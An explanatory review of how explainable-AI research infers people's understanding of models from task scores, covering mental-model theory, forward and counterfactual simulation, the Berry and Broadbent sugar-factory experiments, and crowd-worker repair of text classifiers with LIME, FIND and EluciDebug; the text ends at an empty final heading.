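# Task performance as evidence that people understand an AI model

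## Why understanding of a model is measured through tasks

Explainable AI research tries to make machine-learning models understandable to the people who build them, use them or are affected by their decisions. It has produced heatmaps that mark the parts of an image a classifier relied on, lists of the training examples that most influenced an output and, more recently, chatbots that discuss their own behaviour with a user. In this field, an explanation is any information that a person receives to show why a model behaves as it does. An explanation works if the person understands the model better afterwards, but nobody can measure understanding directly. Researchers therefore give people a task, such as predicting what the model will do, changing it in an intended way, finding its faults or learning something from it, and use the score as a proxy for understanding.

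### Mental models

The score should track what is usually called a mental model, a person's internal representation of how a system works. People use this representation to explain and anticipate what the system does. The idea goes back to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik. According to *Reasoning about possibilities*, Craik proposed that the mind builds small-scale models of reality and runs them faster than events unfold, so that the results can guide action. He required only that a model have the same inputs and outputs as the thing it simulates. His example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of geared shafts that forecasts the tides but looks nothing like the earth, the moon or the sea. The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird, whose theory began with how people understand discourse, set a stricter requirement that the structure of a mental model correspond, as far as possible,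 to the structure of the situation it represents.

These two conceptions lead to different tests. Somebody who anticipates every output of a system has a complete mental model of it under Craik's conception, but under Johnson-Laird's could still have the inner structure wrong. Much work on computing uses Craik's conception for practical reasons. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) point out in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* that a person can have a workable mental model of a refrigerator's controls without knowing the thermodynamic cycle behind them.

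Donald Norman, who studied how people deal with everyday devices, thought real mental models were messier than either theory suggests. As Block and Ragan (2020) summarise his view in *Micro-entries*, they are unstable over time, coloured by emotion and superstition, and often limited to a small part of what an interface communicates. A person's mental model may therefore keep changing as they use the system, leaving no fixed version to retrieve. Errors in a mental model can still do harm. For example, Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, describe a programmer who mistakenly believes that a coding agent cannot read the files on a project's ignore list, and may therefore send confidential data to an outside company.

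Researchers have many ways of asking people what they think, and Block and Ragan list problems with each. People who think aloud during a task tend to fall silent when the mental load is high, and prompting them to continue may disturb the thinking under study. In interviews afterwards, they overgeneralise and forget details. Showing them a replay of their session helps them recall the order of events, but they still misremember their reasons or make them up. Concept maps, in which a person draws the parts of a system and the links between them, take practice to do well. People also tend to overrate their grasp of how things work, as the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil documented in 2002. They find gaps in their understanding when they try to write it down.

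Drawings, interviews and spoken thoughts are behaviour too, and researchers have to interpret them. In this sense, there is no way to observe a user's mental model directly, as Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020) say in *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*. Researchers make the same kind of inference from a transcript as from a test score, though the transcript may feel closer to the mind. Still, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, hold that people can describe how they understand a system if the researcher guides their reflection well, and that different methods of eliciting mental models can converge.

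Methods for eliciting people's mental models of AI systems rest on different assumptions. In *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026) reviewed 88 studies that used such methods and concluded that the choice of method depended more on the type of system and the habits of each research community than on any theory of what a mental model is. Two studies can therefore both report on "users' mental models" but measure different things.

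### The concept function and two goals

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose that a language model should teach users how it works. Over a conversation of many turns, it would infer what the user knows and misunderstands, and use this to improve the user's mental model of it. They accept that the resulting mental models cannot be evaluated directly, so they use proxies instead.

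In their notation, a concept function f takes a language model's input x and output y and returns a value c = f(x, y), which records the property someone wants to understand. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether two common cold remedies are safe to take together. One concept function, for a concept that people define, returns 1 if the chatbot responds as people think it should, by answering a harmless question or declining a dangerous one. Another returns 1 if the chatbot would refuse the question, reasonably or not, so its value depends only on the chatbot's behaviour.

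Kim and colleagues' "improve" goal concerns concepts that people define. The user learns enough about the original model M to produce a changed model M′, and the test is whether f(x, M′(x)) is better than f(x, M(x)) on average over many inputs x. They also limit how far M′ may differ from M in other respects, since otherwise the user could swap in a better model. Their "learn" goal concerns concepts that belong to the model. The person looks at a new input, and perhaps the output, and makes a guess ĉ, which is scored by how often it matches the true c.

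Sometimes nobody can look up the true value of f, for example when a chess program relies on a strategic idea that has no answer key. Kim and colleagues then use an end-task metric instead, which is a score on something people want done. Their example is a rise in a player's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, and it is based on an earlier study in which grandmasters learned from the chess program AlphaZero. But chess strength is not quite the same as understanding the program, and a player's rating can rise through practice alone.

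They raise the objection that their own "improve" test may measure nothing more than model improvement, since other methods that involve no interpretability might raise f as much or more. They reply only that a model's proactive assistance can be added to any method. This answers a worry about usefulness but not the objection about measurement, as one of their own illustrations shows. A model tells a developer that it understands a code base poorly and suggests putting the documentation into its standing instructions. If she pastes in the documents, she gets a better M′. The average of f is the same whether she learned something about the model's weak spots or followed the suggestion without thinking about it.

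This matters more for Kim and colleagues than it would for most engineers. They value human understanding for its own sake and as a way for people to keep up with increasingly capable models, not just as a means to better results. A test that users can pass without understanding the model does not measure progress towards that aim.

### Real tasks, simplified tasks and no people at all

Been Kim had sorted such tests eight years earlier. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, divide evaluations of explanations into three kinds:

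- Application-grounded evaluation puts real users on the real task, for instance doctors making diagnoses. Doshi-Velez and Kim want the results set against how well explanations written by humans help other people with the same task.
- Human-grounded evaluation keeps the people but simplifies the task, so that lay participants can do it cheaply and in large numbers.
- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. It scores a formal property, such as how few features a model uses, and makes most sense once experiments with humans have shown that the property helps them.

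Two of the human-grounded tasks recur throughout the later literature. In forward simulation, a person receives an input, usually with an explanation, and predicts the model's output. The prediction is correct if it matches that output, even when the model is wrong. If a classifier mistakes a husky for a wolf, the participant should say "wolf". In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the model's output on the original input. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask the participant what would have to change in the input to produce a desired output, and they allow for variants. In a common variant, the experimenter changes the input and the participant predicts the new output.

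Kim and colleagues' "learn" test is forward simulation with a concept in place of the raw output. Their chess rating is application-grounded, as they say, and so is the "improve" test when people use the model in practice. Forward simulation tests a person's mental model more directly, but it is far from any task a user wants done. An application-grounded score has practical value, but it can depend on many things besides understanding.

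A control group rules out some of those causes. Davis and colleagues recommend giving everyone the same task and model outputs, but withholding the explanation from a randomly chosen group. The difference in performance between the groups is the uplift from the explanation. When the task is to predict the model's behavior, researchers call this uplift the simulatability gain, which is accuracy with the explanation minus accuracy without it. Random assignment makes it reasonable to attribute the difference to the explanation, but doesn't show how the explanation helped. It may have given people a better mental model, but it could also have helped in other ways.

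### How a score can mislead

Inferring understanding from a score means reasoning from an effect to one of its possible causes. A good score is strong evidence to the degree that people who understand the model achieve it much more often than people who do not. For forward simulation, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) states the assumption that if neither domain knowledge nor visual intuition can help, people who predict an AI's decisions above chance must have learned something about the underlying rule.

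A task score can misrepresent how well a person understands a model. The person may score well even though their account of the model is wrong or missing, or score poorly even though their account is right.

Popowski and colleagues measured how often people can predict an algorithm's choices without describing its rule correctly. They showed 1,250 people a feed of political posts ordered by one of 25 ranking algorithms, let them practise with feedback, and then asked which of two unseen posts the algorithm would rank higher. Participants also described in their own words how they thought the algorithm worked, and two of the researchers rated each description from 0 (no match to the true rule) to 3 (complete match). Eight per cent of participants predicted at least 80 per cent of the pairs correctly but gave a description that matched the rule weakly or not at all. One woman chose the post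 with fewer words and was right 87 per cent of the time. Her algorithm actually took the number of likes, subtracted twenty times the number of retweets, and divided the result by the number of views.

Eight per cent of 1,250 is about 100 people. Only 133 participants gave a description that matched the rule strongly or completely. Even if all of them scored 80 per cent or better, only 133 of the 233 high scorers (57 per cent) would have known the rule. This figure depends partly on the mix of algorithms, because Popowski and colleagues designed most of the 25 to be hard to work out, so right answers were bound to be scarce.

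Correlation seems to play a larger part here than luck. Where the algorithm sorted by likes, many participants named retweets, replies or views, and on the posts in the study each of those gave the same order as likes in every pair compared, so no score on those posts could have distinguished the right account from the wrong ones. Excluding background knowledge, as *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* requires, would not have helped either, since the participants found the substitute rules in the feed itself. Test items on which the rival rules give different answers would help, which is a good reason to prefer counterfactual simulation when the experimenter can choose the changes.

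More rarely, participants in the same experiment understood an algorithm without succeeding at the task. A few worked out algorithms to which the researchers had added random noise, such as "most likes, with noise". Someone who knows that rule will still get pairs wrong, because the noise is unpredictable. When the rule had no noise, participants with a complete match could nearly always use it, averaging 97.5 per cent. Other tasks require more than understanding. A recruiter might know exactly why a screening system marks down applicants with career breaks but fail any test that asks her to repair it, because she cannot write code. A poor score on a repair task is therefore weaker evidence of ignorance than a poor score on a simple prediction task.

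### Understanding as a set of abilities

Some philosophers would object that this way of talking treats understanding as something hidden behind performance. In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) propose describing understanding by what a person can do with a system. They distinguish six clusters of abilities and illustrate them with an AI system that ranks job applicants.

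| Ability | What the person can do | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising | Read an output for what it stands for | The manager sees that April has rank 10 |
| Assessing | Judge whether an output is inadequate | April judges whether her rejection was discriminatory |
| Predicting | Anticipate the output for a given input | A job consultant expects April to rank well |
| Intervening | Act on the system to reach a chosen result | April adds details that carry weight; a developer alters the model |
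| Explaining | State causes, or parts and how they interact | Someone names the features that led to the ranking |
| Designing | Specify a whole system that meets set requirements | A developer builds a fair and accurate ranker |

The list runs roughly from less to more demanding, with intervening and explaining on the same level, but a person can have one ability without the others. A person can learn to predict by watching inputs and outputs, without knowing what happens in between. To intervene, a person has to reason backwards from a wanted result to the change that would produce it, which usually requires knowing what to alter. Only explaining requires putting that knowledge into words. Kim and colleagues' "improve" test therefore bears on intervening and their "learn" test on predicting, and neither requires an explanation. A good score on either test supports a claim about the ability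 it tests, but a claim about the other abilities needs further argument.

Speith and colleagues consider both failures as objections. The first objection is that a person may understand without having the abilities. They reply that abilities need only capture the concept of understanding well enough to be useful. The opposite objection is that people can parrot an explanation or guess correctly by luck. They reply that parroting doesn't count as explaining and lucky guessing doesn't count as predicting. Careful experimenters can detect both by asking for the explanation in other words or for predictions on a range of changed cases. This reply works better against luck than against the example of the woman who counted words, because she really could predict the algorithm's output on posts like those she had seen. On this view, she had one form of understanding, limited to such posts, and lacked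 another.

Speith and colleagues concede to those with a more demanding idea of understanding that tests of ability are only "fallible proxies". Stuart, in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, would make the standard stricter in a different way, by requiring skills instead of abilities. Skills are learned and specific to a task, and the person is responsible for having them. The philosopher Maya Krishnan goes further and doubts that the concept of understanding is worth the effort. She argues that researchers who want a fair hiring system should test for fairness, without bringing in understanding. Speith and colleagues reply that people often need to know whether a system is fair, in addition to needing it to be fair, and that an account of understanding helps specify what this knowledge requires. Their reply is persuasive for an auditor, but less so for someone who only wants a model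 repaired.

### When performance may stand in for understanding

Hoffman and colleagues propose a procedure that researchers can use before the philosophical questions are settled. They treat the claim that a performance measure also measures the user's mental model as a hypothesis that each line of research has to check. Earlier studies gave them reason for caution. In a 2002 study by St-Cyr and Burns, people who drew better diagrams of a system were no better at predicting its behavior, and in 1984 Berry and Broadbent found that people could run a simulated sugar factory well with a limited or even incorrect understanding of it.

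The procedure begins by eliciting each participant's understanding in more than one way, for example with a diagram and a prediction task. Hoffman and colleagues want participants to justify each prediction in their own words and rate their confidence in it. Because this is laborious, a representative group of 10 to 12 participants is enough. The researchers then break each person's account into concepts, relations and propositions, and calculate what share of an expert's account it contains. In their example, the expert's explanation of a car's cruise control comes to ten concepts, seven relations and six propositions. Later studies may use task performance alone only if it correlates with the quality of the accounts.

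The main weakness is the sample of only 12 people. With so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to differ significantly from zero at the 5 per cent level, so the test could easily miss a moderate relation, and a strong one could depend largely on two or three people. The result also holds only for the system and test items used. If likes and retweets had always agreed in the test posts, the check could not have distinguished people who had found the right rule from people who had found a wrong one that gives the same answers on those posts.

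Even in a larger sample, people's task scores and their descriptions of the rule can agree on average but not for every individual. In Popowski and colleagues' data, average accuracy rose steadily with the quality of people's descriptions, from 55 per cent for those whose description was completely wrong to 90 per cent for a strong match and 97.5 per cent for a complete one. By Hoffman and colleagues' criterion, that is convincing agreement. Yet about a hundred people in the same data scored 80 per cent or more with a description that barely matched the rule or did not match it at all. Agreement of this kind can justify comparing the average scores of two groups, one with an explanation and one without, but it is a much poorer basis for deciding whether a particular person, such as the one responsible for overseeing a system, understands it.

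## A simulated sugar factory controlled without a reportable rule

The simulated sugar factory that made Hoffman and colleagues wary of performance measures comes from two Oxford psychologists, Berry and Broadbent. Their 1984 paper, *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, compared how well people controlled a simulated system with what they could report about it. Broadbent had noticed a mismatch between the two in the 1970s, as Buchner recounts in *Basic Topics and Approaches to the Study of Complex Problem Solving* (1995). Broadbent's participants controlled a simulated city transport system satisfactorily by changing the interval between buses and the price of parking, but did badly on questions about it. The sugar factory's manager is in much the same position as anyone who steers an AI model by trying inputs and watching what comes out.

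### The rule of the factory

The participant tries to bring output to 9,000 tons of sugar and keep it there. On each trial they hire between 100 and 1,200 workers, in steps of 100, and the computer shows the resulting output, which can range from 1,000 to 12,000 tons. If Wₜ is the workforce on trial t in hundreds and Pₜ the output in thousands of tons, the rule is

Pₜ = 2Wₜ − Pₜ₋₁ + N

where N is a random error of −1, 0 or +1, each equally likely. The program replaces any result below 1 with 1 and any result above 12 with 12. Participants do not know the rule. The term that makes it awkward is −Pₜ₋₁, because a high output on one trial lowers the output on the next.

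Suppose a new manager takes over with output at 6,000 tons and guesses that 900 workers will make 9,000 tons.

| Trial | Previous output (tons) | Workers hired | Calculation (thousands of tons) | New output (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 900 | 18 − 6 + 0 = 12 | 12,000 |
| 2 | 12,000 | 700 | 14 − 12 + 1 = 3 | 3,000 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 900 | 18 − 3 − 1 = 14, cut to 12 | 12,000 |
| 4 | 12,000 | 900 | 18 − 12 + 0 = 6 | 6,000 |

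The first result is too high, so the manager cuts the workforce and output falls sharply. Going back to 900 workers produces 12,000 tons again, but keeping them for another trial produces only half as much. To bring output down from 12,000 tons to about 9,000, the manager has to increase the workforce from 900 to 1,000 or 1,100, which is the opposite of what common sense about factories suggests.

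Setting Pₜ to 9 and ignoring the error gives Wₜ = (9 + Pₜ₋₁)/2, so the best workforce is halfway between the previous output and the target. Output can still miss 9,000 tons because of the error and because the workforce changes in whole hundreds, so the experimenters counted anything from 8,000 to 10,000 tons as on target. Fum and Stocco (2003) point out in *Outcome Evaluation and Procedural Knowledge in Implicit Learning* that participants believed only the exact figure counted. Under the experimenters' criterion, someone who applied the halfway rule perfectly would be on target in about 25 out of 30 trials.

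### The effects of practice, instruction and talking aloud

After the task, Berry and Broadbent used a written questionnaire to test what people knew. In one kind of question, people had to predict the next output from the current workforce (600), the current output (6,000 tons) and the next workforce (900). The answer is 12,000 tons, as in the first row of the table. Making this kind of prediction about an AI model would be forward simulation.

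Across three experiments, practice made people significantly better at controlling the systems but no better at answering the questions. Verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control. Talking aloud during the task changed neither, but when Berry and Broadbent combined it with verbal instruction, control improved significantly.

Questionnaire scores rose after instruction, so the questionnaire could detect some gains in knowledge. If the experiment had varied only practice, it could not have ruled out that the questionnaire was too hard or too crude to register what people had learned. The combined condition also shows that people could control the system using what they had been told. Perhaps talking aloud made them apply the instruction to each decision, whereas people who received only the instruction knew something about the system but didn't act on it.

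Other kinds of instruction have helped without any talking. *The Interaction of Explicit and Implicit Learning* (Slusarz and Sun, 2001) reports data from a 1989 study by Stanley and colleagues, in which people worked through 200 trials of the same factory. People without instruction were on target in an average of 1.97 trials out of every ten. Those given the halfway rule averaged 4.00, and those shown 12 correct pairs of inputs and outputs instead averaged 4.63. A manager can use the halfway rule directly to decide what to do next, while the original equation only gives the output for a workforce already chosen, so the manager has to solve it backwards. On the abilities-based view, this is the difference between predicting and intervening. Perfect use of the halfway rule would have put people on target in about eight trials out of ten, twice as many as those given the rule achieved.

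### Why good controllers might know less

Berry and Broadbent also found that people who controlled the systems better tended to answer fewer questions correctly. They calculated ten correlations between control and questionnaire scores under different conditions. Nine were negative, and the average was −0.31, which was significantly below zero, although only one of the ten was significant by itself. Broadbent and his colleagues later distinguished effortful learning, which produces knowledge that people can report, from implicit learning, in which people passively pick up which events go together. The negative correlations suggested that the two might compete.

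Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, offered an explanation that does not need two competing modes. They describe the factory as a finite-state machine, a system with a fixed number of states in which the current state and the input determine the next state. With 12 levels of output and 12 possible workforce sizes, the factory has 144 combinations of state and input, each leading to a next state. The questions cover a sample of these transitions. Somebody who keeps missing the target sees many transitions, and may therefore recognise more of the questions than somebody who reaches the target and stays there, seeing the same few.

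In their first experiment, 38 students at the University of Bonn controlled the factory for two blocks of 30 trials and then answered 12 questions. In the second block, students who were on target more often had seen fewer different transitions (a correlation of −0.40), and those who had seen more transitions answered more questions correctly (0.37). Students correctly answered 44 of 79 questions about transitions they had seen (56 per cent) and 146 of 377 about other transitions (39 per cent). These results fit the explanation, but the correlation it was meant to explain, between control and questionnaire scores, was only −0.10 and not significant.

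Buchner and colleagues thought that a negative correlation between control and questionnaire scores might be hidden by people who learn nothing, and do badly on both measures, and people who work out the rule, and do well on both. A statistical analysis separated ten such people from the other 28, among whom the correlation was −0.73. That figure is weak evidence, because the analysis formed the groups using the same two scores, and removing people who are high on both or low on both lowers the correlation among the rest. Buchner and colleagues put more weight on the number of transitions each person had seen, which the analysis had not used. Among the 28, its correlations with control and questionnaire scores strengthened to −0.67 and 0.64. The grouping may have exaggerated these figures too, but the same pattern was already present in the whole sample.

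The second experiment, with 81 students, tested the explanation by giving one group the same target in all three blocks of 20 trials and the other a new target in each block. As intended, the group with changing targets saw more transitions, 39.5 on average against 31.1. But it answered fewer of the 24 questions correctly, 8.2 against 9.7, when the explanation predicted that it would answer more. Buchner and colleagues suggest that these people saw too many transitions to memorise any of them well. They were relatively good at questions about the smallest and largest workforces, apparently because they had noticed that an extreme workforce always produces an extreme output. So they had learned at least one simple rule as well as individual transitions.

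In the group with a constant target, the correlations resembled those of the first experiment. Control and answers were again negatively correlated, but not significantly (−0.21). Buchner and colleagues conclude that their explanation applies only to the negative correlations, and only to people at an intermediate stage of learning. It might also explain the effect of practice, since further trials near the target add few new transitions. It does not explain why instruction improved people's answers without improving their control.

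They also found a weakness in the control score. Five of the 38 students in the first experiment wrote that about 900 workers were needed for 9,000 tons. Buchner and colleagues simulated 5,000 managers who hired 900 workers on every trial. These managers were on target in an average of 10.3 trials out of 30, while the real students averaged 7.6 in the first block and about 9 in the second. By chance alone, the simulated scores ranged from 0 to 29. Someone who has a mistaken belief about the factory and ignores its behaviour can therefore match or beat the typical participant, and one person's score over 30 trials is weak evidence of what they have learned.

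### Remembered situations or simple habits

Even so, people do improve with practice, perhaps by remembering what worked. In *The role of implicit memory in controlling a dynamic system*, Dienes and Fahey propose that people build up a kind of look-up table that pairs situations with responses that succeeded in them. In experiments published in 1995, they trained people on the factory and then asked them what they would do in particular situations, such as after employing 400 workers and producing 8,000 tons. People tended to repeat their earlier response in situations they had handled correctly before, but did no better than chance in situations that had not come up in training.

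Dienes and Fahey then asked whether people consciously remember the entries in this table. Twenty volunteers practised for two blocks of 40 trials, and the average number of trials on target rose from 8.2 to 13.0. They then chose a workforce for each of the 12 levels of output and judged whether that level had come up during practice. The proportion of correct choices was 0.26 for levels they had met and 0.07 for new ones, though few levels were new after 80 trials and some people had met them all. People were no more likely to choose correctly when they recognised a level than when they did not. On this account, somebody can control the factory without knowing its rule or recalling the experience that guides their choices.

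Fum and Stocco doubt that remembered situations are the main explanation. They gave some people a target of 9,000 tons and then changed it to 3,000, which should have made most remembered successes useless. These people scored 12.8 hits with the new target, almost as many as a group that had practised with 3,000 tons from the start (13.2). Fum and Stocco think people learn which simple habits pay off, such as repeating the last choice if it worked. A computer model that had five such strategies and learned from its successes and failures came close to the human scores. Neither account requires people to know how the previous output affects the next one.

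### Asking for the rule itself

The questionnaire asked people to predict outputs, which did not show whether they could state the rule. Someone could predict correctly by remembering a similar case, or know the rule and still make an arithmetic mistake. Open questions are an alternative, but when Buchner and colleagues asked people to describe how they had controlled the factory, the answers varied too much to score systematically.

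Dienes and Fahey report that Stanley and colleagues scored such descriptions by testing whether other people could use them. They stopped people after every ten trials, asked them to explain aloud, in full, how to do the task, and measured how well others performed when following transcripts of these instructions. The instructions helped only if the speaker gave them at least four blocks after the speaker's own performance had improved. People could control the system before they could explain how, but the gap narrowed with experience. Marescaux (1997), in *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?*, reviewed work on the sugar factory and found little evidence for the strong separation between performance and explanation that earlier researchers had proposed.

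What people can report also depends on the goal they start with. *The effects of learning goals on implicit and explicit learning* (Geddes, 1997) used another of Berry and Broadbent's systems, a simulated person whose responses range from rude to loving. People told to look for the underlying pattern instead of aiming for a particular response could describe the rule. A further experiment indicated that this was not because they had seen a wider range of interactions, so the variety of experience that Buchner and colleagues emphasise cannot fully explain what people can report.

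Controlling the factory, predicting its next output and stating its rule are therefore separate achievements, and a person's score on one does not reliably predict their scores on the others. A low score on the questionnaire may mean that someone has not understood the system, but it may also mean that they spent the session hitting a target, as the experimenter had asked, and saw little of how the system behaves away from that target.

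## Crowd workers repairing a text classifier

The sugar factory's managers chose inputs for a system whose rule stayed the same, but people can also be asked to change the system itself. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, had crowd workers repair a text classifier by deleting words, and measured how much it improved. Kim and colleagues' "improve" goal calls for this kind of test. Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, call it "identify and improve". People look for faults in the explanations and suggest changes, and the resulting gain in test performance is the explanations' score.

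### How LIME gives words their weights

The classifier sorted messages from internet discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It was a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, and this version's calculations were too complicated for people to read directly. Ribeiro and colleagues explained its decisions with their own feature attribution method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). Feature attribution methods score each part of an input by its importance to the output.

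To explain one decision, LIME makes thousands of copies of the post with random words missing and runs each copy through the classifier. It then fits a simple formula to the results, in which every word has a weight and the estimate for a copy is the sum of the weights of the words still in it. If f(z) is the probability that the classifier gives to a class for copy z, and g(z) is the formula's estimate, LIME looks for the weights that minimise

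Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

where π(z) is larger the more closely the copy resembles the original post. The formula may use only a fixed number of words, so that the explanation stays short.

Suppose the classifier gives a post a 0.9 probability of being about atheism. Copies of the post without the word "Posting" get about 0.6, and removing "the" makes no difference. LIME then gives "Posting" a weight of about 0.3 and "the" a weight of about 0. These weights describe the classifier's behaviour only on that post and similar texts, and the explanation can include only words that occur in the post. Within those limits LIME is fairly reliable. On simple classifiers that used at most ten words per text, it identified more than 90 per cent of those words.

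### Three rounds of deleting words

The classifier correctly labelled 94.0 per cent of the posts held back from training, but partly for bad reasons. LIME gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. To test the classifier on other text, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each subject. It labelled 57.3 per cent of these correctly, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

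In the first round, ten workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, each saw ten posts with ten weighted words per post and marked words for removal. The workers had no expertise in machine learning and did not know that the web pages existed. Ribeiro and colleagues then trained a new classifier for each worker, with that worker's marked words removed from the training data. Five users marked words for each of these ten classifiers in a second round, which produced 50 classifiers, and a third round produced 250.

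The experiment compared choosing the posts at random with choosing them by submodular pick. Submodular pick first rates a word as important if it has large weights in many explanations. It then selects posts one at a time, each time choosing the post whose explanation covers new words with the highest total importance.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021) note in their survey, *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, that accuracy on the web pages improved after every round. Submodular pick did better than random choice. Ribeiro and colleagues graph the accuracy of each round but give no figures for it in the text. For scale, a version they had cleaned by hand scored 69.0 per cent on the web pages. That version dropped to 88.6 per cent on the held-back posts, so a researcher who tested only on those posts would have concluded that the cleaning had done harm.

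The three rounds together took just under 11 minutes of work for each final classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that explanations make this kind of repair easy enough for people without machine-learning knowledge. This is a claim about usefulness, and concluding that the workers understood the classifier would require a further inference.

### What the workers needed to know

Anyone asked whether "Host" has much to do with atheism will probably say no, even with no idea how a classifier uses the word. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the workers judged words only by their meaning. LIME still helped by picking out a few dozen influential words from a vocabulary of thousands, but this kind of filter can be useful even if its user learns nothing about the model. The survey by Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni cites similar evidence from a 2009 study by Stumpf and colleagues, in which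 people relied mainly on common sense and knowledge of English to correct a classifier.

The retraining also contributed to the improvement. When a worker deleted "Posting", the learning algorithm determined which words the classifier would rely on instead, so the worker did not have to know them. The improvement from round to round does not show that anyone's understanding grew, because a new set of users worked on the classifiers in each round.

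The workers largely agreed on which words to delete. With submodular pick, they deleted 200 words on average, 174 of which were selected by at least half of the workers. Ribeiro and colleagues take this as a sign that the workers were converging on similar, correct models. But people who share a language and a rough knowledge of religion would agree about these words anyway.

The workers were also far from selective. Three workers who each saw ten posts with ten words apiece saw at most 300 different words, so the 200 they deleted were at least two-thirds of what they saw. With randomly chosen posts, they deleted 157, or at least half. If most of the words shown were quirks of the newsgroups, even someone deleting words at random would have removed many of the harmful ones.

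A control group that deleted words without seeing explanations would show how much workers can achieve with general knowledge alone. If they judged the words LIME selected, without seeing the weights or the classifier's decisions, the comparison would isolate the benefit of seeing how the classifier used each word. If they judged a list of common words instead, the comparison would also include the benefit of LIME's word selection. Deleting the same number of words at random would show how much deletion and retraining help regardless of which words are removed. Having the workers predict the classifier's output on new posts before and after the repair would show whether they had learned anything about the classifier.

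Ribeiro and colleagues ran none of these controls, but a later experiment on the same newsgroups and web pages came close to running the first. *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) used small neural networks with 30 internal features each. For every feature, workers saw a word cloud of the phrases that activated it most and chose whether it fitted Christianity, atheism or either. They did not see which class the network used the feature for. Software compared the majority answer with that class, switched off the features where the two differed, and retrained the final layer.

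On average this removed about 14 of the 30 features. The networks' F1 rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on the web pages but fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on newsgroup posts. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a classifier's positive decisions that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The word clouds told the workers something about the network, but the workers could not have said whether a given feature counted towards Christianity or atheism, and the repair still succeeded. This kind of repair therefore seems not to require an accurate understanding of the model, which Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni call "an important prerequisite towards successful debugging".

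*FIND* also contains a partial substitute for random deletion. On restaurant reviews, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues ranked the features by how well workers' answers matched the network's use of them, and switched off the top, middle or bottom ten. Removing the top ten did the most damage, and removing the bottom ten slightly improved the network. So it matters which features are deleted, and people's judgements help in choosing them. But those judgements may reflect what people know about restaurant reviews more than what they understand about networks.

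In the same study, following the workers' answers on a dataset of abusive messages made the networks more biased against women. Many features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women. Workers sensibly matched these to the "abusive" class, so the features stayed in the networks. Their answers were correct, but asking which class a feature matched did not identify the features that needed removing for this repair. One annotator switched off every feature involving gendered words, which reduced the bias on that dataset but lowered F1 by 4 per cent.

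### Scoring the mental model and the repair separately

The best evidence that understanding and repair go together comes from *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015). In explanatory debugging, a system explains its predictions and the user corrects the system by editing the explanation. The study's program, EluciDebug, looked like an email inbox and sorted messages into hockey and baseball folders. Its naive Bayes classifier combined how often each word had appeared in each folder with how many messages the folder held.

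Seventy-seven people with little or no programming experience had 30 minutes to make the classifier's predictions as accurate as possible, starting from ten labelled messages. Forty saw which words and folder sizes each prediction was based on, and could add words, remove them or drag a bar to change their importance. The other 37 saw no explanations and could only label messages.

Afterwards everyone took a test of their mental model. They read three short messages about swimming and tennis, supposedly the only ones a classifier had learned from, and then said how it would sort 12 new messages and why. The sorting of each new message depended on only one thing: an obvious word, a subtle word with no natural link to the topic, or the relative size of the folders. Kulesza and colleagues ignored the predicted topics, which people could guess, and scored only the reasons. The grader did not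 know which group a participant belonged to.

| Measure | Labelling only | Explanations and word editing |
|---|---|---|
| Mental model score, out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |
| Obvious words, out of 8 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| Subtle words, out of 8 | 2.8 | 6.8 |
| Folder sizes, out of 8 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| F1 with a small set of selected words | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 with all words in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |

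The group with explanations did better on the mental model test and built better classifiers with the word sets that participants had worked with. But when Kulesza and colleagues recalculated the results using every word in the labelled messages, the group that could only label had the better classifiers. That group had labelled 182 messages on average, against 47 in the other group, and the larger word set made use of all that data. The group with the poorer mental models came out ahead because the researchers had changed a technical setting, not because anyone's understanding had changed.

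Across all 77 people, mental model scores and F1 had a modest positive correlation of 0.28. But this figure pools two groups that differed on both measures, and that difference alone can produce a correlation. Assuming that Kulesza and colleagues used the F1 of the classifiers people had worked with, their test statistics imply a correlation of about 0.33 even if the two scores were unrelated within each group. So the result is not evidence that, among people with the same tool, those who understood it better repaired it better. An earlier study by Kulesza and others (2012) is more encouraging. Human instructors taught participants how a system worked, and the quality of the participants' mental models correlated with how well they could control the system.

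The mental model score also has weaknesses. During the test, only the explanation group had a sheet listing the important words, like the one in the program. Most of their advantage came from the subtle words, where such a sheet would help most. They may have been better at reading an explanation in front of them, which is useful, without having a much better mental model. The test also concerned a new classifier of the same type, so it measured whether people knew how such classifiers work in general, not what their own hockey and baseball classifier had learned.

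Despite these reservations, scoring people's reasons was clearly better than scoring only the repair. It showed, for example, that most people in both groups got no credit on folder sizes even though the explanations covered them, which the F1 scores did not show.

### How giving corrections affects people's estimates

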